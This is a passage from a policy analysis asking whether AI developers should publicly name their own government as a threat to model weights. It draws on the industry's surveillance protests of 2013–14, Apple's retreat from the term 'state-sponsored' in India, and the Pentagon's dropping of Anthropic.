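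Sovereign clouds give a company most of the benefit of naming the US government as a threat without having to name it. European buyers know these products are meant to protect them from US government orders, but the company hasn't said so in a statement that American officials could quote. Sovereign clouds therefore reduce B, the gain from naming, for any company that can build something similar.

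AI developers would probably gain less than cloud companies did from calling government spying a threat. Microsoft's encryption protected its customers' emails and files, whereas a promise to keep the NSA away from model weights protects the developer's own property. A bank in Frankfurt that uses Claude has no obvious reason to pay more for that promise. The bank would care about the privacy of its prompts and about losing access to the model, as customers did when the June 2026 export directive took two Anthropic models offline. An AI company could protect prompts with the methods cloud companies use, but it can't do much to prevent a loss of access, short of letting customers keep a copy of the weights.

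### Apple's change of words

The best-known case of a company dropping such language involves a foreign government. Since 2021 Apple has warned iPhone users when it believes that sophisticated spyware has targeted them, and the warnings used to include the term "state-sponsored attackers". In October 2023 several opposition politicians and journalists in India made their warnings public, and Indian officials reacted angrily. In April 2024 Apple rewrote its explanatory page to refer to "mercenary spyware" instead. Reuters, citing a source with direct knowledge, reported that Apple dropped the earlier term after repeated pressure from the Indian government.

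Apple never accused India, and it had said it could not attribute the attacks to any particular state. The words "state-sponsored" were enough to implicate India because the people who received the warnings were critics of its government. That should worry a company that thinks it is always safe to describe attackers only by their level of capability. A phrase like "state-level attackers" offends nobody in a policy document, but readers may take it to mean an American agency if one is caught near a developer's systems.

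The evidence rests on one unnamed source, and the new term has a separate justification, since private firms such as Israel's NSO Group build most of this spyware. Apple's page still acknowledged that such attacks had historically been linked to states. Google, which also sells phones and software in India, has continued to warn its users about "government-backed" attackers, but Apple had more at stake because it was moving a growing share of iPhone production there. The pressure on Apple had nothing to do with defense contracts, and the same was true of Vodafone, which wouldn't identify the governments tapping its network. A government that licenses, taxes or hosts a company can make it careful about what it says without buying anything from it.

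### Which of the 2013 conditions hold in 2026

Microsoft, Google and Cisco spoke out after newspapers had published Snowden's documents about NSA spying, so they could present themselves as victims and hedge with "if true". AI developers have no similar disclosures about covert access to respond to, since no published evidence shows an American agency trying to steal model weights. A company that listed the NSA as a likely thief today would be making the accusation itself. A developer could, however, cite Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic as an example of legal compulsion in a framework without alleging anything new, because the threat is in court records.

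Many companies also protested, and Washington couldn't have stopped buying from all of them. AOL, Apple, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Twitter and Yahoo signed the open letter of December 9, 2013, which urged the United States to take the lead in limiting surveillance. IBM's general counsel wrote in March 2014 that governments should not subvert commercial technologies such as encryption, and Cisco quoted both the open letter and IBM's statement in its own protest. In 2026, by contrast, the leading AI developers compete for the same classified work, as OpenAI showed by quickly making a deal after Anthropic was excluded.

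The third condition, large foreign sales, is partly met. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. But businesses bring in most of its revenue, and consumers abroad may pay little or nothing. Foreign customers also have less to gain from secure model weights than they did from encrypted email.

The government's restraint was the most important condition in 2014, and it is the hardest to count on now. The Obama administration met its critics in the industry, appointed a panel to review surveillance, and in January 2014 settled the lawsuit over publishing the number of data requests. No company is known to have lost a contract for speaking out. The courts disagree about whether Anthropic's designation was punishment for its public criticism, but a board deciding whether to name the government has to allow for the possibility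 that it was. Restraint also depends on the administration, and a framework stays on record for years, so a sentence published under a tolerant president could cause trouble under the next one.

Microsoft and Cisco also had the advantage that the Pentagon couldn't easily do without them. Its desktop computers ran Windows, and Cisco routers connected its bases. Claude was much easier to replace. Some AI products may become as hard to remove as Windows once agencies have built years of work around them, but none were that hard to remove when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic.

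Of these conditions, AI companies could most easily recreate speaking together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which already publishes shared advice on safety and security. The forum could adopt a common sentence, modeled on Cisco's, that commits each member to defend its model weights against any government, including its own. The arrangement would weaken if even one large developer left the sentence out, because the Pentagon could turn to that developer instead.
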